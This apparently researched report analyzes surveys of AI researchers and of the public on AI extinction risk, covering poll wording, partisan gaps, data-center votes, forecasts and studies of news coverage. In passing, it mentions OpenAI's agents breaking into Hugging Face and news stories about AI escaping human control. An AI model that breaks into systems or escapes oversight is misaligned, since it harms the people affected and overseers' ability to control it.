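The poll also suggests that doubts about present methods remain common among less famous researchers. More than half of the Cybernews respondents thought human-level AI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and 69.6% thought superintelligence would. These doubts are not necessarily reassuring, because 26.2% believed that AI systems could already speed up their own development with little human help.

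### Did builders change their minds, or just start talking?

The typical researcher's p(doom) did not rise with the outcry of 2023. AI Impacts ran its survey that October, months after Hinton left Google and the statement on extinction came out, and the median was still 5%. The median reached 10% only in December 2024, and that increase may exaggerate a small shift.

Builders did change their minds about timing. According to Portfolio, the median forecast date for high-level machine intelligence hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but moved more than a decade earlier in 2023. Hinton and Bengio described the same change in their own views. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending in disaster has more reason to talk about the risk if she expects the technology in her own working life rather than her grandchildren's.

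Researchers' willingness to voice their worry changed more than their estimates of the risk. In 2016 a worried researcher still risked ridicule. Ten years later, a senior researcher could keep his job after saying publicly that his employer's products might kill everyone. Worried researchers also make it easier for each other to speak, since signing a letter is much less risky once a thousand colleagues have signed it. Once Anthropic's chief executive had signed, a junior employee there might even have found it awkward to refuse. A long list of names is therefore weaker evidence of courage or conviction than it would have been in 2016.

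Journalists also began to pay more attention. TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) attributes the urgency of September to researchers at leading companies having attached a timeline and a probability to their concerns. But builders had already done that in 2023, and their remarks drew far less attention. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, accepted a range of 10% to 90% for his own p(doom), which is consistent with Hubinger's figure. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that superintelligence could arrive this decade and might lead to human extinction.

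The news around them was different in 2026. According to a Bloomberg analysis relayed in Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, people who predicted catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, while attention went to AI's economic promise and risks. Then the Hugging Face attack gave reporters an event they could connect to the warnings. Reporters also had little reason to write about a researcher who put the risk at 1% and kept working as usual.

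So the public change since 2023 comes more from shorter timelines, greater openness and closer coverage than from a large rise in researchers' estimates of the danger. The evidence for this is stronger for academics than for company staff. AI Impacts collected its latest answers 19 months before the July letter, and researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented in them. Hubinger's 10% isn't directly comparable to the median researcher's 10%, because he was talking about everyone dying within ten years, whereas the survey also covered permanent disempowerment and set no deadline. Nobody has published a representative survey of how many people at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind agree with him.

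## How many members of the public think AI could end humanity?

In late September 2026, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Less than four months earlier, only 27% of registered voters had said that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Most of the 46-point gap probably comes from the difference between asking about concern and asking about likelihood, rather than from a change in opinion.

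The table lists recent American polls, newest first. It describes the questions as pollsters and journalists have summarized them.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults, online | worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | most are worried |
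| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% see at least a moderate risk |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | likelihood of extinction because of AI | 27% say likely |
| Yahoo News and YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults, online | likelihood that AI would destroy humanity | 53% say somewhat or very likely |
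| YouGov | 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens, online | concern about AI causing the end of the human race | 43% very or somewhat concerned |

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides the 73% into 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% not concerned at all. The margin of error was 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Quinnipiac conducted an earlier AI poll by phone in March and probably used the same method in September.

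In the Politico poll, 17% of respondents thought it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). The remaining 15% presumably had no opinion.

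### How much depends on the wording?

Quinnipiac's question was the easiest to agree with, because it asked about concern that AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone can honestly say yes if they put the chance of extinction at 1%, or if they expect a serious threat that humanity will overcome.

Politico's answers are harder to interpret, since "moderate" might mean 5% to one person and 40% to another. Landymore counts the 26% who chose "moderate" toward the terrified majority in his headline, though terrified people don't usually call a risk moderate. Without that 26%, the share falls to 37%. Even "almost certain" is ambiguous, because a person can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity without thinking that it will.

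People can be concerned about extinction without thinking it likely. An AI researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, close to the median in the AI Impacts surveys, might tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, Politico that the risk is moderate, and The Argument that extinction isn't likely. Her answers would be consistent, and she would count towards the 73% and the 63% but not the 27%. The 73% therefore doesn't show that the public is more worried than researchers are.

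But two of the polls asked about likelihood, and their results are still 26 points apart. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the 27%, from The Argument's poll of registered voters. YouGov polled all adults, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Some people might have taken "destroy humanity" to include the ruin of civilization as well as extinction. The phrase "somewhat likely" may matter more, because people can choose it without committing to much.

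In 2023, YouGov asked Americans how likely each of several threats was to wipe out humanity, and 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to do so. In a YouGov poll that April, 46% said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Asking whether this was likely, rather than whether people were concerned about it, should have produced a much lower figure, but the two were almost the same.

The other answers in that poll suggest that people don't use "somewhat likely" to mean a chance of more than half. Of the respondents, 70% said nuclear weapons were somewhat or very likely to wipe out humanity, 62% said the same of an act of God, and 25% said it of an alien invasion. Since 70 and 62 add up to 132, at least 32% must have given one of those answers for both nuclear weapons and an act of God. Humanity can be wiped out only once, so they can't sensibly have meant that each would probably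 do it. Many seem to have meant only that they could imagine it happening.

People give very different answers when they have to choose between threats. In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,128 American citizens to select up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. According to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% selected nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% an asteroid, 16% robots or AI, and only 2% an alien invasion. This question has the opposite fault, since someone who greatly fears AI but fears three other things more won't select it. The true share who seriously expect AI to end humanity could be well above 16%, but the answers about aliens are a good reason to doubt that it is as high as 44% or 53%.

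The recent questions also don't seem to have specified a time frame, so a respondent who calls extinction likely may be thinking of the next 10 years or the next 1,000. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, avoided this problem in an April 2023 poll of 2,444 American adults by asking about the next 10 and the next 50 years.

Respondents may not be thinking of AI acting on its own, either. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, but AI could do that without threatening the species.

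### Has the worry grown?

Pollsters have to repeat the same question to measure a trend, but Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare. YouGov, which has the most useful series on extinction, asks how concerned people are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race".

| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
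|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

The April 2023 figure, from YouGov (2023), is the highest of the five. Concern was slightly lower when YouGov (2023) asked again that November, and ten points lower by the end of 2024, when MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported the result. YouGov (2025) then reported a six-point rise between March and June, which only brought concern back to its November 2023 level. If the March sample was about as large as the June one, the margin of error for that change is nearly six points, so the rise barely exceeds it. The earlier ten-point fall is much less likely to be chance.

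In YouGov's latest result on the same question, 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023 (*Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published by mid-September 2026). The share of conservatives who were concerned barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Unless moderates became much less worried, the national figure must now be higher than it was in 2023.

It's unclear whether this increase came before the events of September 2026, because YouGov may have interviewed people before or after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the 8th. In a related YouGov poll from February and March, 41% of 2,177 Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Anyone who feared that AI would do it should have said yes, so if people answered consistently, no more than about 41% were concerned about AI at that time. At least some of the increase would then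 have come later, perhaps after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. But people don't always answer consistently, and some may not have thought of AI when they read "a technology".

SmarterArticles claims that the September warnings changed the poll results, and cites Politico's 63%. But Politico's pollsters asked about "at least a moderate risk", so their figure can't be compared with the 53% who said "likely" the year before. A majority had already given an alarming answer 11 months before Coxon resigned.

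General opinion of AI also became more negative before September 2026, and then changed little. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. In late September the figure was 53%. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share saying AI was having a negative effect on society rose slightly, from 36% in August to 39% on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that by then 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

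These polls suggest that the warnings reached most Americans without greatly changing their overall opinion of AI. Fear of extinction may still have changed, since someone could come to believe that AI might kill everyone and still find it useful at work. To measure that change, a pollster would have had to ask the same question about extinction in August and again in late September, and none seems to have done so. The safest conclusion is that the worry was widespread before September and that month's events may have added to it.

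### Who is more worried?

In 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI ending humanity, but by September 2026 they were 17 points apart. Politico's pollsters found a smaller gap, with 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who had voted for Donald Trump saying there was at least a moderate risk. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% of each group chose "almost certain". Nearly all the difference came from "significant", which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose.

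President Trump has dismissed the danger, and some of his voters may have followed his lead. But the parties already differed in the February and March poll about technology, in which 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned.

In August 2025, when YouGov limited people to choosing three causes of extinction, the gap reversed, with 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats selecting AI. This is probably because more Democrats used one of their choices on climate change (56%, compared with 12% of Republicans), not because Republicans feared AI more.

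Answers to that question also varied somewhat by age. Among people under 30, 21% included AI among their choices, compared with 11% of those aged 65 or over. The shares of men and women who did so were almost identical, at 16% and 17%. CBS News, however, found that worries about AI harming people varied little by age or party.

Clearer Thinking, an organization that studies reasoning and decision-making, examined 16 concerns about AI using American data from October 2025. Women were slightly more concerned than men overall, and political views made no statistically significant difference. All the personal characteristics in its model together explained only 8% of the variation in concern, so knowing someone's age, sex and politics would barely help predict whether they worry about AI.

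The closest evidence on education is how much people say they know about AI. In late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. In 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. These results count against the idea that the public fears AI because it doesn't understand it. But they don't show that knowledge causes fear, and people who say they know a great deal may overestimate their knowledge.

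Frequent users are less pessimistic about AI's overall effect. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the United States over ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. Perhaps the users of 2023 were unusual in following AI closely, and today's much larger group is more relaxed. People can also find AI useful while thinking that its successors might be deadly.

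In early 2026, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. Most people who have worked in the industry have presumably never built an AI system, so this is weak evidence of what AI builders think.

### Is it only Americans?

YouGov has also asked people in Britain to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. In 2016, 5% chose robots or AI. The share then rose by ten points in 2023, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence as a top threat to human survival* (2023). ChatGPT had become famous by then, and the statement on extinction risk had just been in the headlines, so it's impossible to say which changed people's minds.

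The share of Britons who chose AI rose suddenly but remained a minority. AI was also a minority choice in the United States when YouGov asked Americans the same question two years later. The two results suggest that British and American views don't differ enormously. Neither result shows what people in the European Union, China or India think, and the 73% figure doesn't represent people worldwide.

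### Can online polls measure this?

YouGov draws its samples from an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys for pay. It selects respondents to resemble the population, then weights their answers by age, sex, race, education, past votes and other characteristics. In the August 2025 poll, the weights ranged from 0.052 to 5.115, so one person's answer could count almost a hundred times as much as another's.

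Weighting can give a sample the right share of young women or Trump voters, but it can't correct the result if the young women on the panel are more anxious about technology than those who would never join one. The margin of error doesn't include this kind of error. Quinnipiac University (2026), which also weights its results, warns that unmeasured factors may affect any poll.

A probability-based panel, such as the one the Annenberg Public Policy Center uses, reduces the problem because researchers choose at random whom to invite instead of waiting for volunteers. Annenberg did not ask about extinction, but in February and March 2026, 42% of its respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years. That is close to the 43% of YouGov's respondents who said AI had already had a negative effect on society. The questions differ, but the similar results are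 some evidence that YouGov's panelists aren't unusually afraid of AI.

Joking or careless answers are another problem. In August 2025, 3% of YouGov's respondents selected a zombie apocalypse as one of the most likely causes of extinction. A few such answers make little difference to a result of 73%, but they could make up a noticeable part of the 17% who told Politico that it was almost certain AI could destroy humanity.

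Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster suggests, which is the hardest problem to fix and would affect even a perfect sample. Many may never have thought about extinction from AI until the question came up, and they can answer "somewhat concerned" without much thought. Pollsters could learn more by asking for a percentage, as AI Impacts does, or by asking half the sample how confident they are that humanity will survive AI.

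People's answers still carry some meaning. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, about AI's effect on the country. Their views in the two interviews had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Most people who were pessimistic in the winter were still pessimistic in the summer. It is unknown whether their answers about extinction are equally stable.

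## How much does this worry weigh with the public beside other concerns?

In June 2026, just over a third of people in a 15-country poll ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years. GZERO Media (2026) reports that this put AI ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people and asked about AI development in general, so the figure would include people worried about losing their jobs to software as well as people worried about extinction.

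Other issues came first for American voters in the midterm elections that November. When exit pollsters asked them to pick their most important issue from a list, voters most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy, according to CBS News (2026).

People can sincerely worry about something they seldom think about, so these results are consistent with Quinnipiac's September poll, in which 73% of Americans said they were concerned about AI threatening human survival.

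### People using AI, or AI acting alone?

In Quinnipiac University's poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 40% must have had that concern without choosing autonomous agents as the bigger worry.

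Even if most people worry more about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own, it doesn't follow that they rank extinction second. People using AI could also cause extinction, and an autonomous agent might do only lesser harm, such as emptying some bank accounts.

Pollsters usually ask about more familiar harms one at a time, which makes the harms hard to rank. Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* reports that 46% of Europeans fear AI's demand for their data will make surveillance easier. In Politico's September poll, more than half of the respondents in each of four European countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. These figures don't establish that Europeans worry more about extinction than about privacy, because the surveys covered different countries and used different questions, and "moderate risk" is easy to agree with. A pollster would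 have to put both worries on the same list to find out which is greater.

Many people also worry about jobs. CBS News found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI but concerned that it may take jobs, and respondents in Politico's poll were more likely to think that AI would destroy jobs than create them. Fear of crime and abuse may matter more to women. In all nine countries covered by one survey, men were more positive about AI than women. Dessewffy (2026), in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, suggests that this could be because women suffer most from deepfakes and AI-assisted harassment.

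### What do people want done?

Quinnipiac and Politico both asked Americans about policy in September 2026. Blaze Media reports the full breakdown of answers to Politico's question. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports a third result, from the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
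| Quinnipiac | importance of guardrails for AI | 91% very or somewhat important |
| Quinnipiac | requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac | what AI companies should do about the pace of development | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Politico | whether to pause or continue developing more advanced AI | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
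| AP-NORC | the present pace of development | 64% too fast |

Quinnipiac's two cautious groups add up to 77%, far more than the 48% who chose a pause in Politico's poll. Differences in the answers offered probably explain much of the gap. Quinnipiac let people say they wanted companies to slow down, but Politico offered only a pause or continued development, so people who wanted something in between had to pick one of those or say they didn't know. The CBS News poll that month also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

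Politico's pause option also combined the claim that AI is already good enough with the view that developers should pause to reduce the risks. Someone who wanted a pause but still hoped for an AI that could cure her illness might not have agreed that today's systems are good enough.

The 86% support for safety standards is weak evidence that people would make a sacrifice for safety. The question mentioned slower development, but that is a drawback only to people who want AI to advance quickly, and 77% of the same respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop. Politico's question was a harder test because it mentioned the significant benefits that further development could bring, and fewer people chose caution.

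Support for these policies is a poor measure of how many people fear extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, 25% were not concerned about human survival, so at least 11% of all respondents supported safety standards without that concern. They may have been thinking of fraud or faulty medical advice. In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, so at least 15% of all respondents saw that risk but didn't choose a pause.

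Some of them may have worried about losing a race with China. Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue, compared with 58% and 28% of Kamala Harris's voters. Irtafax, a Ukrainian-language news site, reports that nearly half of Trump's voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if that meant taking risks.

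### What did Politico find in other countries?

Politico's poll covered 12,407 adults in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, and some reports of it mix up the questions. The share who wanted a pause in AI development was 50.8% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany, but the Russian site 72news.ru presents these figures as the shares who see a risk from AI. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian article that closely follows Politico's own, reports that support for a pause was highest in Britain, at 51%, and lowest in Germany, at 45%.

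Higher shares, between 55% and 65%, saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The figure was 62.3% in France (Loupia, 2026, *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*), while Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried. On average across the six countries, 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with 17% in the United States.

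In every country with both figures, more people saw a risk than wanted a pause. Fewer still, between 30.6% and 39.8%, supported continuing. In several countries, most people also said it was acceptable for their country to fall behind in AI if that meant a safer and more responsible approach.

### Did worry about AI change votes?

The best evidence on voting is about data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. In the NBC News exit poll from the November 2026 midterms, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.

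These figures are less impressive than they sound, because voters can name as many major factors as they like. In the CBS News poll, about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. A pollster learns more by making voters pick one factor.

When voters could decide on data centers directly, they approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting construction, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The measures ranged from an outright ban in Ohio to a 180-day moratorium in Maine, though one in Kansas was about battery storage.

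That article draws on an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% of whom opposed data centers in their own communities. Opponents explained why in their own words, and 28% of their answers mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life (noise, for example), and 10% utility bills. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. One person in this last group wanted AI to be "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale, which could reflect a fear of extinction but doesn't clearly express one.

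Among opponents of data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This suggests that the issue may have helped Democrats, but doesn't prove that it did. Many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centers, and some voters may have liked the candidate first and then adopted her opinion. The researchers also asked about people's intentions in August, not how they voted in November.

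Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* calls opposition to data centers and fear of extinction "two distinct channels of opposition". They may not be completely separate, since CBS News found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were also the ones who opposed a data center nearby. But people can expect harm from AI for many reasons. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, said data centers represent voters' fear of being replaced by AI and of rising energy prices. He didn't mention extinction, though he would have had good reason to if that had been what voters talked about.

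Some candidates therefore probably lost votes over AI in 2026, but the reasons people gave were mostly about their own town and household. Voters who cared about extinction may also have struggled to vote on it, because an issue can decide a vote only where the candidates disagree about it.

### Do experts worry less than the public?

Two organizations have asked experts and the public the same questions, and their results seem to contradict each other. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found experts far more optimistic about AI than the public. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, all from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Its experts were U.S. residents who had written papers or given talks for AI conferences, and they included specialists in AI policy and ethics as well as people who build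 AI.

| Pew, 2024 | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| Expect a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |

However, both groups wanted more personal control over AI, and Pew Research Center found that both worried regulation would fall short.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that experts and superforecasters thought an AI disaster more likely than the public did. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked all three groups how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public said 35%. The experts were from the institute's standing panel,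 LEAP, which includes economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists and people from AI companies, so many of them don't build AI.

Pew and the institute questioned different experts almost two years apart, but their results would be compatible even if both groups held the same views. The threshold of fifty deaths is low, and forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Someone who expects AI to run a great many systems will expect one of them to fail badly within 25 years. Similarly, an aviation engineer may be almost certain that another airliner will crash by 2050 and still think air travel is a good thing.

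The 35% is also a reason to doubt some of the more frightening polls. If AI wiped out humanity by 2050, it would kill at least 50 people, so nobody can consistently think extinction by then is more likely than AI killing at least 50 people. Yet in October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. The samples differed, and some people may expect extinction only after 2050, but the vagueness of "somewhat likely" probably explains more of the gap.

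The institute then asked about a much bigger catastrophe, in which AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. It asked how probable this was overall and in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median answers, with the overall figures taken from Insider.gr.

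| Catastrophe by | Superforecasters, overall | Experts, overall | Experts, slow progress | Experts, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 0.88% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2.4% | 5% | 2% | 10% |

Extinction is only one way this could happen, so no forecaster should give extinction a higher probability over the same period. The experts' 5% by 2100 is half the 10% median in AI Impacts' latest survey, but AI Impacts set no deadline and also counted permanent disempowerment.

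Superforecasters were more worried than experts about the smaller disaster but less worried about the larger one. They seem to expect AI accidents but to doubt that many will grow into catastrophes. Forecasters with this view argued that early disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

The panel's reasoning supports the public's preference for slower AI development. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because governments and societies have less time to adapt. Some might still vote against a pause, since they may also expect faster progress to bring benefits sooner.

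### Why use something that might end humanity?

People are using AI more and more, according to GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of polls mostly from North America and Europe. Yet in YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end the human race.

Perhaps people don't believe very firmly that AI could cause human extinction. Dessewffy reports that in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% of people gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know when asked about AI's merits. People who haven't decided whether AI is good or bad are unlikely to have a settled opinion on whether it will kill everyone. The large effects of question wording on poll results also suggest that many people form an opinion on extinction only when a pollster asks for one.

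Others may believe it but feel unable to do anything about it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% didn't have much, while only 3% had a lot. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the public has had "virtually no input into the AI revolution", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. People who distrust a company can still vote for somebody who promises to regulate it, so distrust doesn't necessarily mean they feel powerless. But the votes on data centers fit this explanation fairly well, because AI in general is hard to vote against and a data center is one of the few parts of it that a town can refuse.

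People can also reasonably fear AI and use it every day. Suppose an AI company has 100 million customers and one of them, a nurse, cancels her subscription because she fears extinction. The company continues as before, but the nurse loses the help she was getting with her paperwork. She would do more to reduce the risk by supporting rules that bind every company. People who fear climate change and drive to work are in the same position.

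If many people reason like the nurse, we should find them using AI and asking for regulation at the same time. Dessewffy reports that people in all nine countries surveyed used AI, saw benefits in it and wanted rules instead of bans. In the Ipsos survey, support for government regulation was strongest in Africa and the Middle East, where people were also the most positive about AI's benefits. Neither survey singled out people who fear extinction, though, so they show that the combination is common but not that this fear explains it.

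Using a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that somebody's fear is insincere. Voting is a better test, because a law would affect every company and voting takes the nurse little effort. The fear looks weaker there, since voters put the economy first. But a voter who sees a 5% chance of extinction this century may also have rent due on Friday, and it would be unfair to conclude that she doesn't believe the 5% because she voted with her rent in mind.

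## Does the news cover privacy more than long-run AI risk?

News articles that report harm from AI mention privacy nearly twice as often as human extinction or the collapse of civilization. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, looked at such articles from 27 countries and found privacy risks in 13.6% of them and existential risks in 7.2%. But they counted every article that mentioned a risk, however briefly. Journalists often mention privacy in passing, so it is harder to say which of the two is the main subject of more articles.

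Privacy is easy to miss in their results because it isn't one of the six main categories. They put it under "legal and rights-related risks", together with discrimination, violations of basic freedoms and online crime. One article could count in several categories.

| Category | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | lost jobs, deception, election interference | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
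| Cognitive | emotional harm, overreliance, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | hate speech, sexual images, incitement to violence | 8.3% |
| Existential | extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | energy and water use | 1.9% |

Allaham and colleagues list content safety ahead of cognitive risks in their abstract, but cognitive risks have the higher percentage. Much of the gap between the 32.9% and the 7.2% comes from harms other than privacy, such as discrimination, which appeared in 13.0% of articles. Concluding from those two figures that privacy gets more than four times as much coverage as extinction would be a more serious mistake than misordering the two risks.

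### How reliable is the count?

Allaham and colleagues searched GDELT, a database of online news, for 41 terms such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition", and found about 1.2 million English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept only the 163,314 articles from national outlets whose political leaning a fact-checking website had rated. They could download only 42,853 of these, because most of the others had disappeared or required a subscription or registration.

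OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then picked out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarized each harm in one sentence. This produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the whole collection.

The hand-sorted sample is a useful check because it doesn't depend on GPT-4o's judgement about categories. The researchers put 72 harms under privacy and 38 under existential risk, almost the same ratio as in the full count.

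GPT-4o found 95% of the 38 harms that people had labelled existential, but a quarter of the harms it gave that label belonged in other categories. It therefore used the label about 48 times, or 10 more than people did. It also overused the legal and rights category, though by less. If it made similar errors in the whole collection, the 7.2% is probably a little too high, and privacy's true lead may be slightly larger than the published one.

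As printed in the appendix, the instructions to GPT-4o also mistakenly define existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, which is almost word for word the definition of another category, ethical risks. GPT-4o found 95% of the warnings about extinction, which is unlikely if it followed this definition. Either it relied on the category's name, or the mistake appears only in the printed version.

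The sample covers 27 countries, but American outlets supplied 43% of the downloaded articles, and none came from Latin America. Coverage of existential risk didn't vary enormously by region, at 6.7% in North America and 9.0% in Europe.

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% vs. 6.8%), although by 2026 liberals were the more worried group in American polls. In Oceania the figure for right-leaning outlets was 23.1%, the highest anywhere. But that may represent only three articles out of 13, a total that would also fit the 61.5% of the same outlets' articles that covered societal risks.

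### Does loss of control sometimes come out ahead?

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) seems to reach the opposite result. It again used GPT-4o to sort harms from 12,385 articles, published by 105 outlets in six countries during the same months. This time the categories were the seven in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risks. "AI system safety, failures and limitations" came ahead of "privacy and security" in four of the six countries.

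| Country | Privacy and security | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.4% | 20.1% |
| United Kingdom | 15.4% | 18.9% |
| India | 15.9% | 14.8% |
| Australia | 16.6% | 14.4% |
| Israel | 18.8% | 21.4% |
| South Africa | 15.0% | 18.4% |

Across all the countries' articles combined, privacy and security accounts for 14.9% and safety and failures for 19.1%. But the second category is much broader than loss of control. It includes AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, but also AI that doesn't work well, AI whose decisions nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems.

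In this category, right-leaning American outlets tended to write about AI wiping out humanity or escaping human control, while left-leaning ones tended to write about unreliable systems, such as a ChatGPT with crude guardrails that users could easily get around. Both kinds of article count as the same risk in the percentages.

The privacy category includes security flaws that let hackers break into AI systems, which may not involve anyone's personal data. It also leaves out malicious surveillance, which the MIT scheme puts under misuse, so news about a government using AI to spy on its critics could add nothing to the privacy figure.

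GPT-4o worked with narrower subcategories, including one for AI that pursues its own goals and one for breaches of privacy. Allaham and colleagues could have compared these two directly, but published only the totals for the seven broad categories. The six-country results therefore don't contradict the 27-country ones, but they add little independent support, because the same researchers took both samples from the same database and period.

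### What did people find when they read the articles?

For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three graduate students read and coded 208 articles that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022. Each article had to discuss AI in its title or first paragraph. Students who coded the same articles agreed closely.

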